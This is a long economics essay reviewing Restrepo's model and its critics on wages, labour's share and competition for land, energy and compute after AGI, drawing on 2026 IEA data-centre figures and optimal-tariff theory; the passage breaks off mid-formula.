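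*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation. Restrepo's paper is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary.

Labour's share of income falls to zero because people's work is equivalent to a fixed amount of compute, while the economy's compute keeps growing. Wages stay above zero, but in this version of the model they eventually stop growing.

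In another version, AI also does scientific research, and the resulting knowledge makes all work more productive. Discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates, and Restrepo uses a number β to measure how quickly. If compute grows at a rate g, knowledge grows at g / β in the long run and output at g + g / β. His formula for output implies that wages grow at the same rate as knowledge. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, for example, wages grow by about 10% a year and output by about 30%. Wages then double roughly every seven years, while labour's share of income halves roughly every three and a half. The wage growth depends on new knowledge raising the output of a human hour as much as that of a machine-hour.

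### How much compute is a worker worth?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (simple calculations) per second. Computing capacity is usually measured in the same unit, called flops. All the world's computers together could perform about 10¹⁵ flops in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ more recently. On these figures, they match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ flops as the capacity of all human brains combined, but in the paper it is the upper estimate for one.)

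If we value each of eight billion people at the compute of one brain, we can calculate the largest share of income that labour could receive once AI does all bottleneck work.

| World computing capacity (flops) | Maximum labour share at 10¹⁶ flops per person | Maximum labour share at 10¹⁸ flops per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 44% |
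| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |

Compute would have to grow by a factor of about 100,000 to 10 million from its level in the first row before labour's maximum share fell to around half. Restrepo also cites a speculative estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ flops, which would make that share practically zero.

Wages, however, depend on how much compute an AI system needs to do someone's work, which could be very different from the capacity of their brain. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives rough figures of 10¹⁴ operations for an hour of cognitive work and 10²¹ for an hour of physical work. By Restrepo's figures, an hour of brain activity is about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²¹ operations. Moravec's paradox is the observation, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, that reasoning is much easier for computers than the perception and movement that people manage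 without effort.

Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² flops in 2025. By his figures, this could replace about 360 billion cognitive workers but only 36,000 physical ones. Since AI had not replaced all cognitive workers in 2025, either his estimate of the compute needed to replace one is far too low or something other than compute was holding AI back. Bara also simulates an economy in which AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. But the simulation treats 10²² operations as the world's capacity per year instead of per second, so these dates have little value.

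### A proof of the autarky guarantee

Restrepo's assumptions imply that people as a group can't earn less than they could produce alone, for any amount of compute and any level of AI capability.

Let X be the work that people and AI do together, and let p(ω) be the marginal product of each kind of work in that economy, which is also its price. Let x be the work that people would do if they lived without AI, and F(x) what they would produce. Diminishing marginal products, applied to changes in the whole mix of work, imply that

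F(x) ≤ F(X) + the sum of p(ω) × [x(ω) − X(ω)].

The right-hand side estimates the output from x by starting at X and valuing every change at current prices. This estimate can't be too low, because as the economy does more of one kind of work, each extra unit adds less to output than its current price, and as it does less of another, each lost unit reduces output by more than that price.

With constant returns, paying every unit of work its marginal product uses up the whole output, so F(X) equals the sum of p(ω) × X(ω). These terms cancel, which leaves

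F(x) ≤ the sum of p(ω) × x(ω).

What people could produce in autarky is therefore worth at most what the same work would earn at the AI economy's prices. Their actual wages must be at least that high, because everyone can keep doing the work they would do in autarky or switch to work that pays better.

In the care-and-goods economy, people alone would make 50 units of each product, for a real income of 50. With 10 or more machine-hours in the AI sector, that output is worth 550 units of goods, for a real income of about 87. When everyone moves into care, they earn 1,000 units of goods, for a real income of about 158.

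Restrepo proves the same result with a thought experiment. A small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces what such a group produced before AGI. The rest of the economy loses the group's marginal product, which equals its wages. Competitive markets already maximise output, so the move can't increase total output. The group's wages must therefore be at least as large as its output in the zone. The group has to be small because wages equal the lost output only when few workers leave. It also has to include every skill in the same proportions as the whole workforce, because a group of only translators, for example, couldn't produce its own food.

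If production also needs land or other scarce resources, people in the zone need them too. The proof still works if x includes these resources, but it then applies to people's total income from everything they own, rather than to their wages alone. Restrepo accepts this and replies that people own land just as they own their labour. That is reassuring for humanity as a whole, but not for people who own no land.

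### What the average hides

Restrepo concludes that average wages are higher after AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But many wages can fall even as the average rises. Suppose half of the people in the care-and-goods economy can only provide care and the other half can only do factory work. Without AI, both groups earn 1 unit of goods an hour. When the AI sector has plenty of machine-hours, carers earn 10 units and factory workers still earn 1. Care now costs ten times as much in goods, so the factory workers' real income falls by 68%. The carers' real income rises to 3.16 times its old level, and average real income rises by 74%.

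The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute, so it doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, make this point among other criticisms in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's paper. They doubt that workers would benefit if today's partial automation became full automation, citing David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

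Restrepo's own proofs allow for this. More compute never reduces total wages if AI capabilities stay the same, but improving what AI can do with its compute may reduce them, as happened in the care-and-goods economy when AI improved only at care.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

How wages reach their long-run level depends on whether compute or know-how holds AI back.

If AI systems can already do the work but compute is scarce, the transition is gradual. Firms first use AI for the tasks that need the least compute. The wages of people who do such a task decline slowly as they move to other tasks. Once they have all moved, their wages rise again, because the growing AI sector makes their remaining work more valuable. The cycle repeats until firms start using AI for the task that needs the most compute, and from then on these workers' wages follow the price of compute. Total wages rise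 throughout.

If compute is plentiful but AI doesn't yet know how to do some of the work, wages can change suddenly. Suppose the AI sector has 1,000 machine-hours and can't provide care. Buyers still want to spend half their income on care, so its price is 1,000 units of goods, and people earn half of the world's income. If AI then learns to provide care at 10 machine-hours per unit, the price drops to 10 units of goods. The human wage falls by 99% in goods and by 90% in real terms, and people's share of world income falls from 50% to about 1%. They are still 3.16 times as well off as they would be without trade, but anyone who took out a mortgage based on the old wage could struggle to repay it.

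High pay for work that AI can't yet do may therefore be temporary. Lichtenberg compares the sudden transition with the American building trades in 2026, when construction workers on data centres earned about 32% more than those on other projects. This fits the model, since AI's growth was increasing demand for work that it couldn't do, but it is weak evidence because any building boom raises construction wages.

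Restrepo considers these two transitions extremes and expects elements of both. Thompson and colleagues agree that different kinds of work will probably face different limits, which would make the path complicated.

### Work that only people can do

The result that labour's share approaches zero depends on AI being able to do all bottleneck work. Bara's important change to Restrepo's model is to make some essential physical work impossible to automate. He presents his paper as relaxing an assumption that all tasks take the same compute to automate, but Restrepo already lets this vary between tasks. If buyers spend a fixed share of their income on the work that can't be automated, labour keeps the same share however much compute there is, as in the two-good economy when AI could not provide care. If automating the work instead takes a very large but finite amount of compute, labour keeps its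 share only until the economy has that much to spare.

Thompson and colleagues give sport as an example of work that compute may never replace, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. They add that the economy could grow without limit even if AI couldn't do such work, as long as the work was supplementary. AI would only need to master enough tasks to sustain growth, and labour's share could still approach zero.

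In his slides, Restrepo replies that human art and sport will have to compete with AI-generated entertainment. He also doubts that work with cultural value can be a bottleneck, because cultures value such different things. He jokes that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia. He argues that even if everyone came to value some form of art without limit, only a select few people would see their wages rise.

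This last reply is convincing for sport, because millions of people can watch the same match. It is less convincing for nursing or teaching, where someone has to spend time with each patient or small group of pupils. If people insisted on human carers and kept spending a fixed share of their income on them, many workers could earn rising wages.

Demand for human work isn't enough by itself to maintain labour's share of the economy. Benzell mentions a Jewish tradition in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of a priestly family. Andrey Fradkin, the podcast's other host, can imagine a virtual kohen. But even if families insisted on a human one, five coins would become a smaller and smaller fraction of a growing economy, unless silver became much more valuable. For labour to keep its share, people would have to spend more on human work as they became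 richer.

Checking what AI systems do might be work of this kind. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that growth will depend on people's capacity to verify AI's output and take responsibility for it. The cost of doing tasks falls with the price of compute, while the cost of checking them depends on human time and experience. They think using one AI system to check another creates false confidence because the two share blind spots. In Restrepo's terms, human verification would be a bottleneck that AI couldn't take over, and checkers' wages would rise as compute grew.

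But Catalini and colleagues also predict that many firms will find it profitable to use AI output without checking it. In that case, checkers would earn much less than their work was worth to society, unless the law made firms liable for the harm they caused. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because firms will stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts, and existing experts will supply the data that trains their replacements. That might raise the remaining experts' wages for a while, but it would also enable AI to do their work sooner.

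### Tastes, compute costs and tools

Constant returns to scale may also be a poor description of what people want. Restrepo's function F covers both how the economy makes things and how much people value them, so constant returns mean that doubling everything doubles people's welfare. Thompson and colleagues object that richer people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. Some goods, such as the best house in a town, are valuable mainly because others can't have them.

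Such changes in spending could speed up or slow down the rise in wages, but they don't remove the ceiling on the price of work that AI can also do. A shift towards care would raise wages permanently only if buyers insisted that people provide it.

It may also take a long time to reach Restrepo's long run. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Many tasks would still cost far more to do with AI than with people. One study they cite estimated that, for some tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stopped growing, labour would keep a positive share of income.

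Better algorithms can substitute for better chips. According to Thompson and colleagues, progress in language-model algorithms from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while hardware became 45 times more efficient. As in the care-and-goods economy, their effect on wages depends on whether algorithms improve equally at everything or mostly at the work where people had the smallest disadvantage.

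Benzell and Fradkin think higher wages are likely but find the argument from a no-AGI zone unpersuasive. When they recorded the podcast, Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gave 80%. Benzell also thought it more than 90% likely that labour's share of income would fall from about 60% to perhaps 20% or less, but less than 10% likely that it would fall below 1% in that time. These are personal guesses, and reading the paper hardly changed them.

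Fradkin asks what a person could usefully do in a fully automated chip factory, given that people have to be fed. In Restrepo's model, an hour of human work always adds some value because it replaces some compute. In a real factory, a person may need lighting, safe walkways and instructions. If these cost more than the compute the person saves, no firm would hire that person at any positive wage. People could still work for one another, but they would lose the gains from selling their labour to the AI sector.

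Benzell's main objection is that investment in AI may leave people with worse tools. Compute is the only capital in Restrepo's model, so people's hourly output stays the same. In practice, someone may buy a robot instead of a computer for an employee. If nobody replaced human workers' equipment and an hour of human care then produced only half a unit, the wage in the care-and-goods economy would fall from 10 units of goods to 5. The autarky guarantee would still hold, because the loss of equipment would also reduce what people could produce without AI. If AI's owners outbid everyone else for scarce land or energy, the effect could be similar. The case for well-paid human work in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* relies on limits on AI that don't also apply to people.

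## Noah Smith's argument and the competition for land and energy

In March 2024, Noah Smith published a widely discussed argument on his blog, Noahpinion, that comparative advantage could protect human jobs. He accepted that AI might one day do every job better than people. But he thought most people might still have well-paid work, much of it similar to today's, because there would never be enough compute to use AI for everything.

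Smith illustrates this with a doctor's appointment. In one hour, a human doctor produces $200 of value and an AI system produces $1,000. But the compute that the AI system needs could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000 of value. The human doctor has no such valuable alternative for her hour, so she sees the patient even though the AI system would produce five times as much value.

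Her job security depends on what "five times better" means. Suppose compute becomes more plentiful, and the best other use of the same amount is worth only $800. If AI can treat five patients in the time she takes to treat one, each AI appointment costs $160 of compute, and she can keep her job by charging $160. But if the difference is in quality, a patient can pay $800 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 and come out $200 ahead. Her appointment is worth only $200, so she would have to work for nothing to match that.

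The models in earlier sections measure AI's advantage by how much it produces. The software engineer Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, objected that quality often matters more. Many workers handle something valuable, such as a patient or a delivery van, and a worse worker wastes it. A reader replied that demand for AI to work on fusion power and cure diseases would make it too expensive to use as a driver. That reply holds only while compute has such valuable alternative uses. Newman also pointed out that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having AI do it, and that the jobs left to people might change too quickly for them to retrain.

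### A limit that applies only to AI

Smith's argument needs a "producer-specific constraint," his term for a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. He chose compute because human brains and muscles don't use any. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. In a passage of his 2024 post that Newman quotes, Smith warned that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford electricity or food. He expected governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting AI's use of resources. Newman replied that this was a prediction about politics and no longer an argument from comparative advantage.

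Newman asked Smith, in emails he later published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, why a ruler who cared only about output would use resources to keep people alive instead of building chip factories. Compute is limited at any given moment, but over several years builders can turn land, energy and materials into more of it. Smith had suggested that the rising cost of each new generation of chip factory, a pattern known as Rock's law, might set a lasting limit on compute. Newman answered that firms could build more factories of the previous generation, and Smith agreed.

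They also agreed that people would have plenty of work as long as something limited how far resources could be turned into AI. The limit could be natural or set by governments, for example by capping the electricity that data centres use. Without such a limit, many people could become destitute unless society shared the wealth. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced every human skill.

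When Smith republished the post in March 2026, he put this condition at the top. He now explains that he had claimed only that well-paid work for everyone was possible, partly because AI might face limits that don't apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres can use. He thinks the economic danger is that AI will take too much of the land and energy people need, rather than all of their jobs. He favours some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants.

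The clarification makes the argument much weaker as a forecast. A permanent shortage of compute would protect workers whatever governments did, but if the shortage is temporary, workers depend on laws that don't yet exist.

### One plot of land

An example shows why it matters whether both sides need the same resource. A worker grows 10 sacks of grain a year on a plot of land. Of these, 6 go to the worker as wages and 4 go to the landowner as rent. Then machines arrive that can use the same plot to produce output worth 15 sacks a year, after covering their own costs.

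If machines are plentiful, their operators compete for land and bid the rent paid to the landowner up from 4 sacks to 15. A farm that employed a person would produce only 10 sacks, so it couldn't cover the rent even if it paid the worker nothing. The worker loses the job and its 6-sack wage, although the plot now produces 5 more sacks than before.

In the care-and-goods economy, people could always sell an hour of care, because care took only their time. Here, work also takes land, and a worker has to produce enough to cover what the land could earn without them. The next table shows how a worker's wage varies with the quality of the machines. It assumes that a person needs 2 sacks a year to live.

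| Output of the plot with machines, after their costs (sacks) | Rent | Wage | Can a landless worker live on the wage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | No |
| 15 | 15 | No job | No |

When machines can produce 9 sacks on the plot after covering their upkeep, the farm still employs a person who produces 10. But it pays that person only the 1-sack difference, and they need 2 sacks for food. Workers can therefore become unable to live on their wages before machines outproduce them. This happens because the person's output after subtracting food is only 8 sacks, which is less than the machines' 9.

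In the care-and-goods economy, an hour of human care replaces a tenth of a machine-hour. If land and energy are all that limit the number of machine-hours, the same reasoning implies that people can live on their wages only if the land and energy used to provide the food, housing and power that support an hour of their work could run less than a tenth of a machine-hour.

The result changes if machines are scarce. If a large country has only enough machines for a few plots, farms still rent the other plots for about 4 sacks and pay workers about 6. The machines' owners also pay about 4 sacks in rent and keep the other 11. Smith's argument depends on this kind of limit, which a shortage of chips or a cap on data centres could provide.

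### What the guarantee protects

The autarky guarantee still holds when machines use the land, but, as in Restrepo's proof, it covers people's total income from their labor and property, not just their wages. For example, someone who farms their own plot might get 10 sacks a year without machines. They could keep farming, but if they rented out the plot for 15 sacks and stopped working, their income would rise by half even though their wage would fall to zero.

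Workers who own no land have none to rent out and could grow nothing on their own. Even an income of zero would therefore leave them no worse off than if they did not trade at all.

Owning a little land may not be enough to protect a worker's income. Before the machines, a worker who owned a fraction s of a plot received 6 + 4 × s sacks. Afterwards, they receive 15 × s. They break even only if they own 6/11 of a plot, or about 55%. Someone with a tenth of a plot sees their income fall from 6.4 sacks to 1.5. But the share needed to break even shrinks as machines improve. If machines produced 150 sacks on each plot, about 4% of a plot would be enough.

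The guarantee also depends on what people own at the time. A farmer who sells their land to an AI company and spends the money has no more protection than someone who never owned land. If AI systems traded on their own account and gradually bought the land, humanity as a whole could lose its protection in the same way.

Owners could share the gain and still be better off. A 40% tax on the rent of 15 sacks would replace the worker's lost 6 and leave the owner with 9, more than twice the old rent. The tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land, because nobody produces land. A ban on machines would also preserve the worker's 6 sacks, but the economy would lose 5 sacks on every plot. Unlike the tax, though, a ban would let workers keep earning their own living, so they wouldn't depend on future governments to keep paying them.

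In his emails to Newman, Smith suggested something similar to the tax, which was that governments could nationalise natural resources and pay the income to everyone, much as the Alaska Permanent Fund pays residents a dividend from investments built up with the state's oil money. He thought this would be easier than collective ownership of AI and would eventually have the same result. He is right in the example of the plot, because competition lets the machines' owners recover only their costs and the whole gain goes into rent. But if chips or the best AI models stayed scarce, the gain would go to their owners, and a fund holding only land and energy would miss most of it.

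### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could become too low to live on. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, published the article. Like Restrepo, Barnett considers AI that can do every kind of work, so adding AI systems to the economy has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

Barnett uses a standard formula for production, known as Cobb–Douglas:

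output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, which gives constant returns to scale. As in Restrepo's model, workers earn their marginal product, which in this formula is a × output / L. If labour and capital both grow by a factor x while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of x^(−c).

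The following table applies the formula with illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| What grows 1,000-fold | Wage, compared with before | Improvement in technology that would keep the wage level |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 6% | 16-fold |
| Labour and capital | 50% | 2-fold |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% | None |

Barnett thinks the first row could describe the early years of AGI, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. But AI would also help build railways and make discoveries, so he thinks wages could plausibly keep rising for many years.

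He expects discoveries to run out eventually. If technology improved by 1% a year for 30,000 years, productivity would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AI and capital to the same amount of land pushes wages down.

In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and the shortage of workers pushes wages back up. With AI, a shortage of people no longer has this effect. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AI system that can do the same work, and that system might use less energy than a person needs.

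Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years (by 2045) and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years (by 2125). These probabilities are his own judgement and don't come from the formula. The 20-year estimate has to depend mainly on the chance that AI grows much faster than the equipment it works with. His argument about the limits of technology can't support it, because he thinks those limits are still far away.

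Scarce land alone would take a long time to have such an effect under this formula. With the exponents in the table, a million-fold increase in labour and capital would cut wages by 75%, and a fourfold improvement in technology would make up for it. But the Cobb–Douglas formula assumes that landowners' share of income stays the same however scarce land becomes. If nothing could easily replace land, their share would rise and wages would fall faster.

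Barnett also points out that low wages need not mean low welfare, because people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity. He is "broadly optimistic", but adds that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case very low wages would be disastrous.

### Tabarrok's reply

The opposite view comes from the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He points out that workers have received 50% to 60% of all income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did in 1800. He explains this by four effects of automation:

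- It makes people richer, so they buy more of everything, including things that other people make. Farm machinery made food cheaper, and people spent the savings on textiles and cars.
- It encourages investment in equipment that makes the remaining workers more productive. Computers replaced people who did calculations by hand but made secretaries and engineers more valuable.
- It often improves on older machines without displacing anyone.
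- It creates new tasks, such as building and supervising the machines.

Tabarrok also argues that less skilled workers have already faced something like AGI. Over three centuries, population growth, better transport and global communications exposed them to competition from many millions of more capable people, and their incomes still rose.

Barnett and others answered that human labour could be worth something and still not pay enough to live on. As one of Tabarrok's readers put it, AI can make human labour practically worthless without being free, as long as it is plentiful and costs less than keeping a person alive.

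In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responded by conceding that high wages aren't guaranteed. He also put less weight on comparative advantage, attributing the historical rise in wages mostly to technology and capital, which grew faster than the labour force.

His main criticism of Barnett is that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. If they were, AI that could do the work of ten software engineers would also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes. When AI's advantage over people varies between tasks, more AI increases what each extra person adds to physical output, because that person frees AI for the tasks where its advantage is largest.

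Tabarrok acknowledges that wages could fall anyway if the things people make became so abundant that their prices dropped. He expects better technology, more capital and spending by AI's human owners to prevent this. He would worry more if AI's intelligence stagnated while robots caught up with people at physical work. As in the case where the AI sector improves only at care, this would make AI's advantage over people more even across tasks, and it would add little to economic growth.

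His criticism weakens Barnett's formula, which adds human and AI labour together, but it doesn't show what happens when both need the same land. People and AI are also imperfect substitutes in the care-and-goods economy, yet people there would still earn too little to live on if supporting them took more land and energy than running the machines they replace.

Labour's steady share of income is also weak evidence about AGI, because no machine in the past 200 years could do everything people do. The rise in wages while the population grew is better evidence for Tabarrok's argument. It shows that technology can raise wages faster than land scarcity lowers them for a very long time, at least when the number of workers grows no faster than human populations do.

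### Work that does not pay enough to live on

Another reader of Tabarrok's first post recommended an article by Charles Dillon, who writes as Charles D., and said it argues that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will have enough to eat. The LessWrong writer claywren made a broader version of this criticism in February 2026, in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*. The post responds to an essay by David Oks, who had argued that ordinary people don't have to worry about AI taking their jobs.

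Claywren accepts that some human work will probably remain valuable, but objects that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive the gains. A growing market also doesn't necessarily help the workers who used to supply it. When manufacturing moved to China, world output grew, but many American factory workers never recovered. AI could similarly lead to far more video but far fewer video production jobs if one person can do the work of a director, an editor and a sound designer.

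Claywren concludes that who owns the AI systems matters more than how many jobs there are. In the plot example, who owns the land matters in the same way, because whoever owns the resource that stays scarce receives most of the gain.

A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* agreed that wages could become arbitrarily low, but pointed out that prices would probably fall too. People would be worse off only if wages fell faster than prices. This is true on average, but prices don't all have to move together, and food and housing take a lot of land.

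Suppose someone earns $100 a day and spends $40 on food and housing and $60 on everything else. AI makes everything else ten times cheaper, but competition for land triples the price of food and housing. The usual measure of real income, which assumes that people keep spending the same fractions of their income on each, would rise to more than 2.5 times its old level. But the same food and housing now cost $120 a day, more than the person's entire income. An average across all goods can hide this problem because cheap software and entertainment can't replace food.

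### Electricity and grid connections in 2026

The clearest sign of competition for resources so far is data centres' demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* that this demand would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That implies data centres use roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year now. The whole world used 28,600 in 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*, which cites another IEA publication. Data centres' share is therefore just under 2%, and it would be about 3% in 2030 if total demand kept growing at the rate the IEA forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

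AI accounts for only part of this, but it is growing quickly. In 2025, electricity use rose by 17% in data centres and by 50% in those that focus on AI, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World electricity demand rose by only 3% that year. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Their estimated capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach about 50 when they are complete. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* compares that final figure to Great Britain's power demand.

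Competition is much fiercer in some places than in the world as a whole. In Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia, developers plan more data-centre capacity than the local grid's current peak load, though the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report on the IEA's findings, says that new rules prioritise credible applications for grid connections, projects that bring their own power and projects that can vary their consumption. Applicants in many places still wait years.

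Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues to connect to the grid, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This figure includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries as well as data centres, so much of the queued capacity would make electricity more plentiful. The IEA estimates that better use of existing grids could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

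Unlike the plot of land, grid access doesn't automatically go to the highest bidder. Regulators and grid operators decide who connects and when, so a shortage may first appear as a longer wait and only later as a higher price. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices, and this delay could help explain why. A data centre can lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity and the operator pays its share of the costs, but households pay more if a utility has to build new power lines and substations and spreads the cost over everyone. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* describes local opposition to data centres over this risk.

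Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. By August 2026, they had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for data centres in the United States, according to Portfolio. That is 50% more than the current capacity of all the world's data centres, though late turbine deliveries will hold much of it back. On-site plants relieve the grid but still compete with ordinary power stations for gas and turbines.

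The supply of electricity can grow, unlike the supply of land. Renewable power plants take one to five years to complete, but transmission lines can take three to five times as long. For many years, data centres could therefore compete with other users for electricity in some regions, even if the world had plenty of energy overall.

Some limits on AI still hardly affect people, such as the shortage of advanced chip packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA lowered its outlook for data-centre electricity use because of shortages of packaging, memory chips and power equipment. Smith's argument relies on limits like the packaging shortage. Manufacturers are trying to end that shortage, and if they succeed before utilities can expand the grid, competition for power will become more important.

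## One seller or one buyer on the AI side

With 1,000 machine-hours in the care-and-goods economy, competition among AI buyers keeps the price of care at 10 units of goods. If the buyers acted as a single buyer, they could push the price down to almost 1, and nearly all the gains from trade would go to the AI sector instead of to people.

### What a single buyer would offer

People will sell care for anything above their autarky price of 1. Suppose the single buyer offers 1.01. People still put all 100 hours into care, keep 50 units and sell the other 50, but they now receive 50.5 units of goods in return instead of 500. Their real income falls from 3.16 times the autarky level to 0.5% above it.

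The buyer keeps almost 9 units of goods on every unit of care, or about 450 in total. That is less than half of one per cent of the AI sector's income, but losing it reduces people's income by two-thirds. The autarky guarantee still holds, but people now get roughly the guaranteed minimum instead of far more.

The buyer could gain more with an all-or-nothing offer. At a price of 1.01, people keep 50 units of care, although the AI sector gives up 10 units of goods for each unit of care it makes. If the buyer demanded 84 units of care for 158 units of goods, people would be about as well off as without trade, and the buyer would gain about 680 units of goods instead of 450. It could get the same result by letting people trade at a price of 10 and charging them about 680 units of goods for permission to trade.

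Owning all the machine-hours isn't enough for a company to gain at people's expense. Suppose it rents them out to competing firms and doubles the rent. AI-made goods then cost twice as much, but so does AI-made care. People can therefore charge twice as much for their own care, and their real income doesn't change. The company would also have to control who buys people's care, or charge people more for goods than it charges other buyers.

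Many independent owners would struggle to keep the price low. At a price just over 1, any one of them could offer 2, attract all the care it wanted and still save 8 units of goods on each unit of care. A single owner wouldn't have this problem, and neither would many AI agents that followed the same instructions.

People could respond by selling jointly. This can't raise the price above 10, but it could keep the price from falling to 1. If the two sides split the 680 units evenly, people would have about 2.1 times their autarky income. They might not get an even split, though, because if the talks failed, they would lose about half of that income, while the AI sector would lose less than 1% of its own.

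### The optimal tariff

Countries have many competing importers, so it usually takes a government to use a country's buying power, which it can do with a tariff. In the care-and-goods economy, AI buyers won't pay more than 10 units of goods for human care, including tax. If the AI sector's government taxes imported care at 100%, people receive 5 and the government collects the other 5.

| Tariff on human care | Price people receive | Human real income, compared with autarky | Tariff revenue (units of goods) |
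|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | × 3.16 | 0 |
| 100% | 5 | × 2.24 | 250 |
| 400% | 2 | × 1.41 | 400 |
| 800% | 1.1 | × 1.05 | 444 |

AI buyers pay 10 in every row, so people bear the whole tax. A tax on the goods the AI sector exports would have the same effect.

In most models, a tariff also reduces the amount of trade, so a government can set it too high. The optimal tariff is the rate that is best for the country imposing it. The usual formula is

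optimal tariff = 1 / (ε − 1),

where ε is the percentage by which the partner buys more of the country's exports when they become 1% cheaper. If ε is 5, the optimal tariff is 25%, and if it is 2, the optimal tariff is 100%. In the care-and-goods economy, people sell 50 units of care for whatever goods they can get, which makes ε equal to 1. The formula then sets no upper limit, and the government can raise the tariff until people are almost back in autarky.

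*Tariff wars in the Ricardian Model with a continuum of goods* (Opp, 2010) studies this problem in the many-goods model of Dornbusch and colleagues. A country's optimal tariff is the same for every product, and when two countries set tariffs against each other, the larger one sets the higher rate. Size here depends on productivity as well as the number of workers, so an AI sector with few but very productive machines would count as large.

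A large enough country can end a tariff war better off than under free trade, as John Kennan and Raymond Riezman showed in 1988 and Constantinos Syropoulos in 2002. *A larger country sets a lower optimal tariff* (2019) recounts these results and disputes the usual view that the optimal tariff rises with a country's size. The usual view still fits the care-and-goods economy, where a very large AI sector could impose a high tariff at almost no risk to itself.

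Economists disagree about how much market power actual countries have. Ralph Ossa estimated in 2014 that countries in an all-out tariff war would choose tariffs averaging about 60%. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026), a study of the 2025 American tariffs, puts the best rates for the United States at only 0–10%. Different assumptions about the trade elasticity don't explain the gap, because changing them hardly affects the newer estimate.

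*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) compares the size of 80 economies with a measure of their power over their trading partners. An economy's output accounts for about 78% of the variation in power, while its size relative to its trading partners accounts for 96%. The measure can't show how often governments use their power. But it suggests that people would be in a weak position if they traded mainly with one very large partner, because a country that faces a high tariff can often sell elsewhere, and these people could not.

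### AI as an import with one seller

A company can also take the gains by being the only seller of something people want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) modelled a small country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. They suggest the model also roughly describes a country with its own AI companies if those companies' profits don't reach most of its people.

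The country has two sectors. The service sector employs skilled and unskilled workers. In the other sector, each firm makes its own variety of a product, and AI can replace all of the unskilled workers. The monopolist can charge these firms an access fee to use AI and a usage fee for each unit they produce. Each firm also pays a licence fee to its own government, which shares the money among households.

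Firms will use AI only if going back to workers would not be more profitable. The highest usage fee they will accept is

m × [F / (F + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − s,

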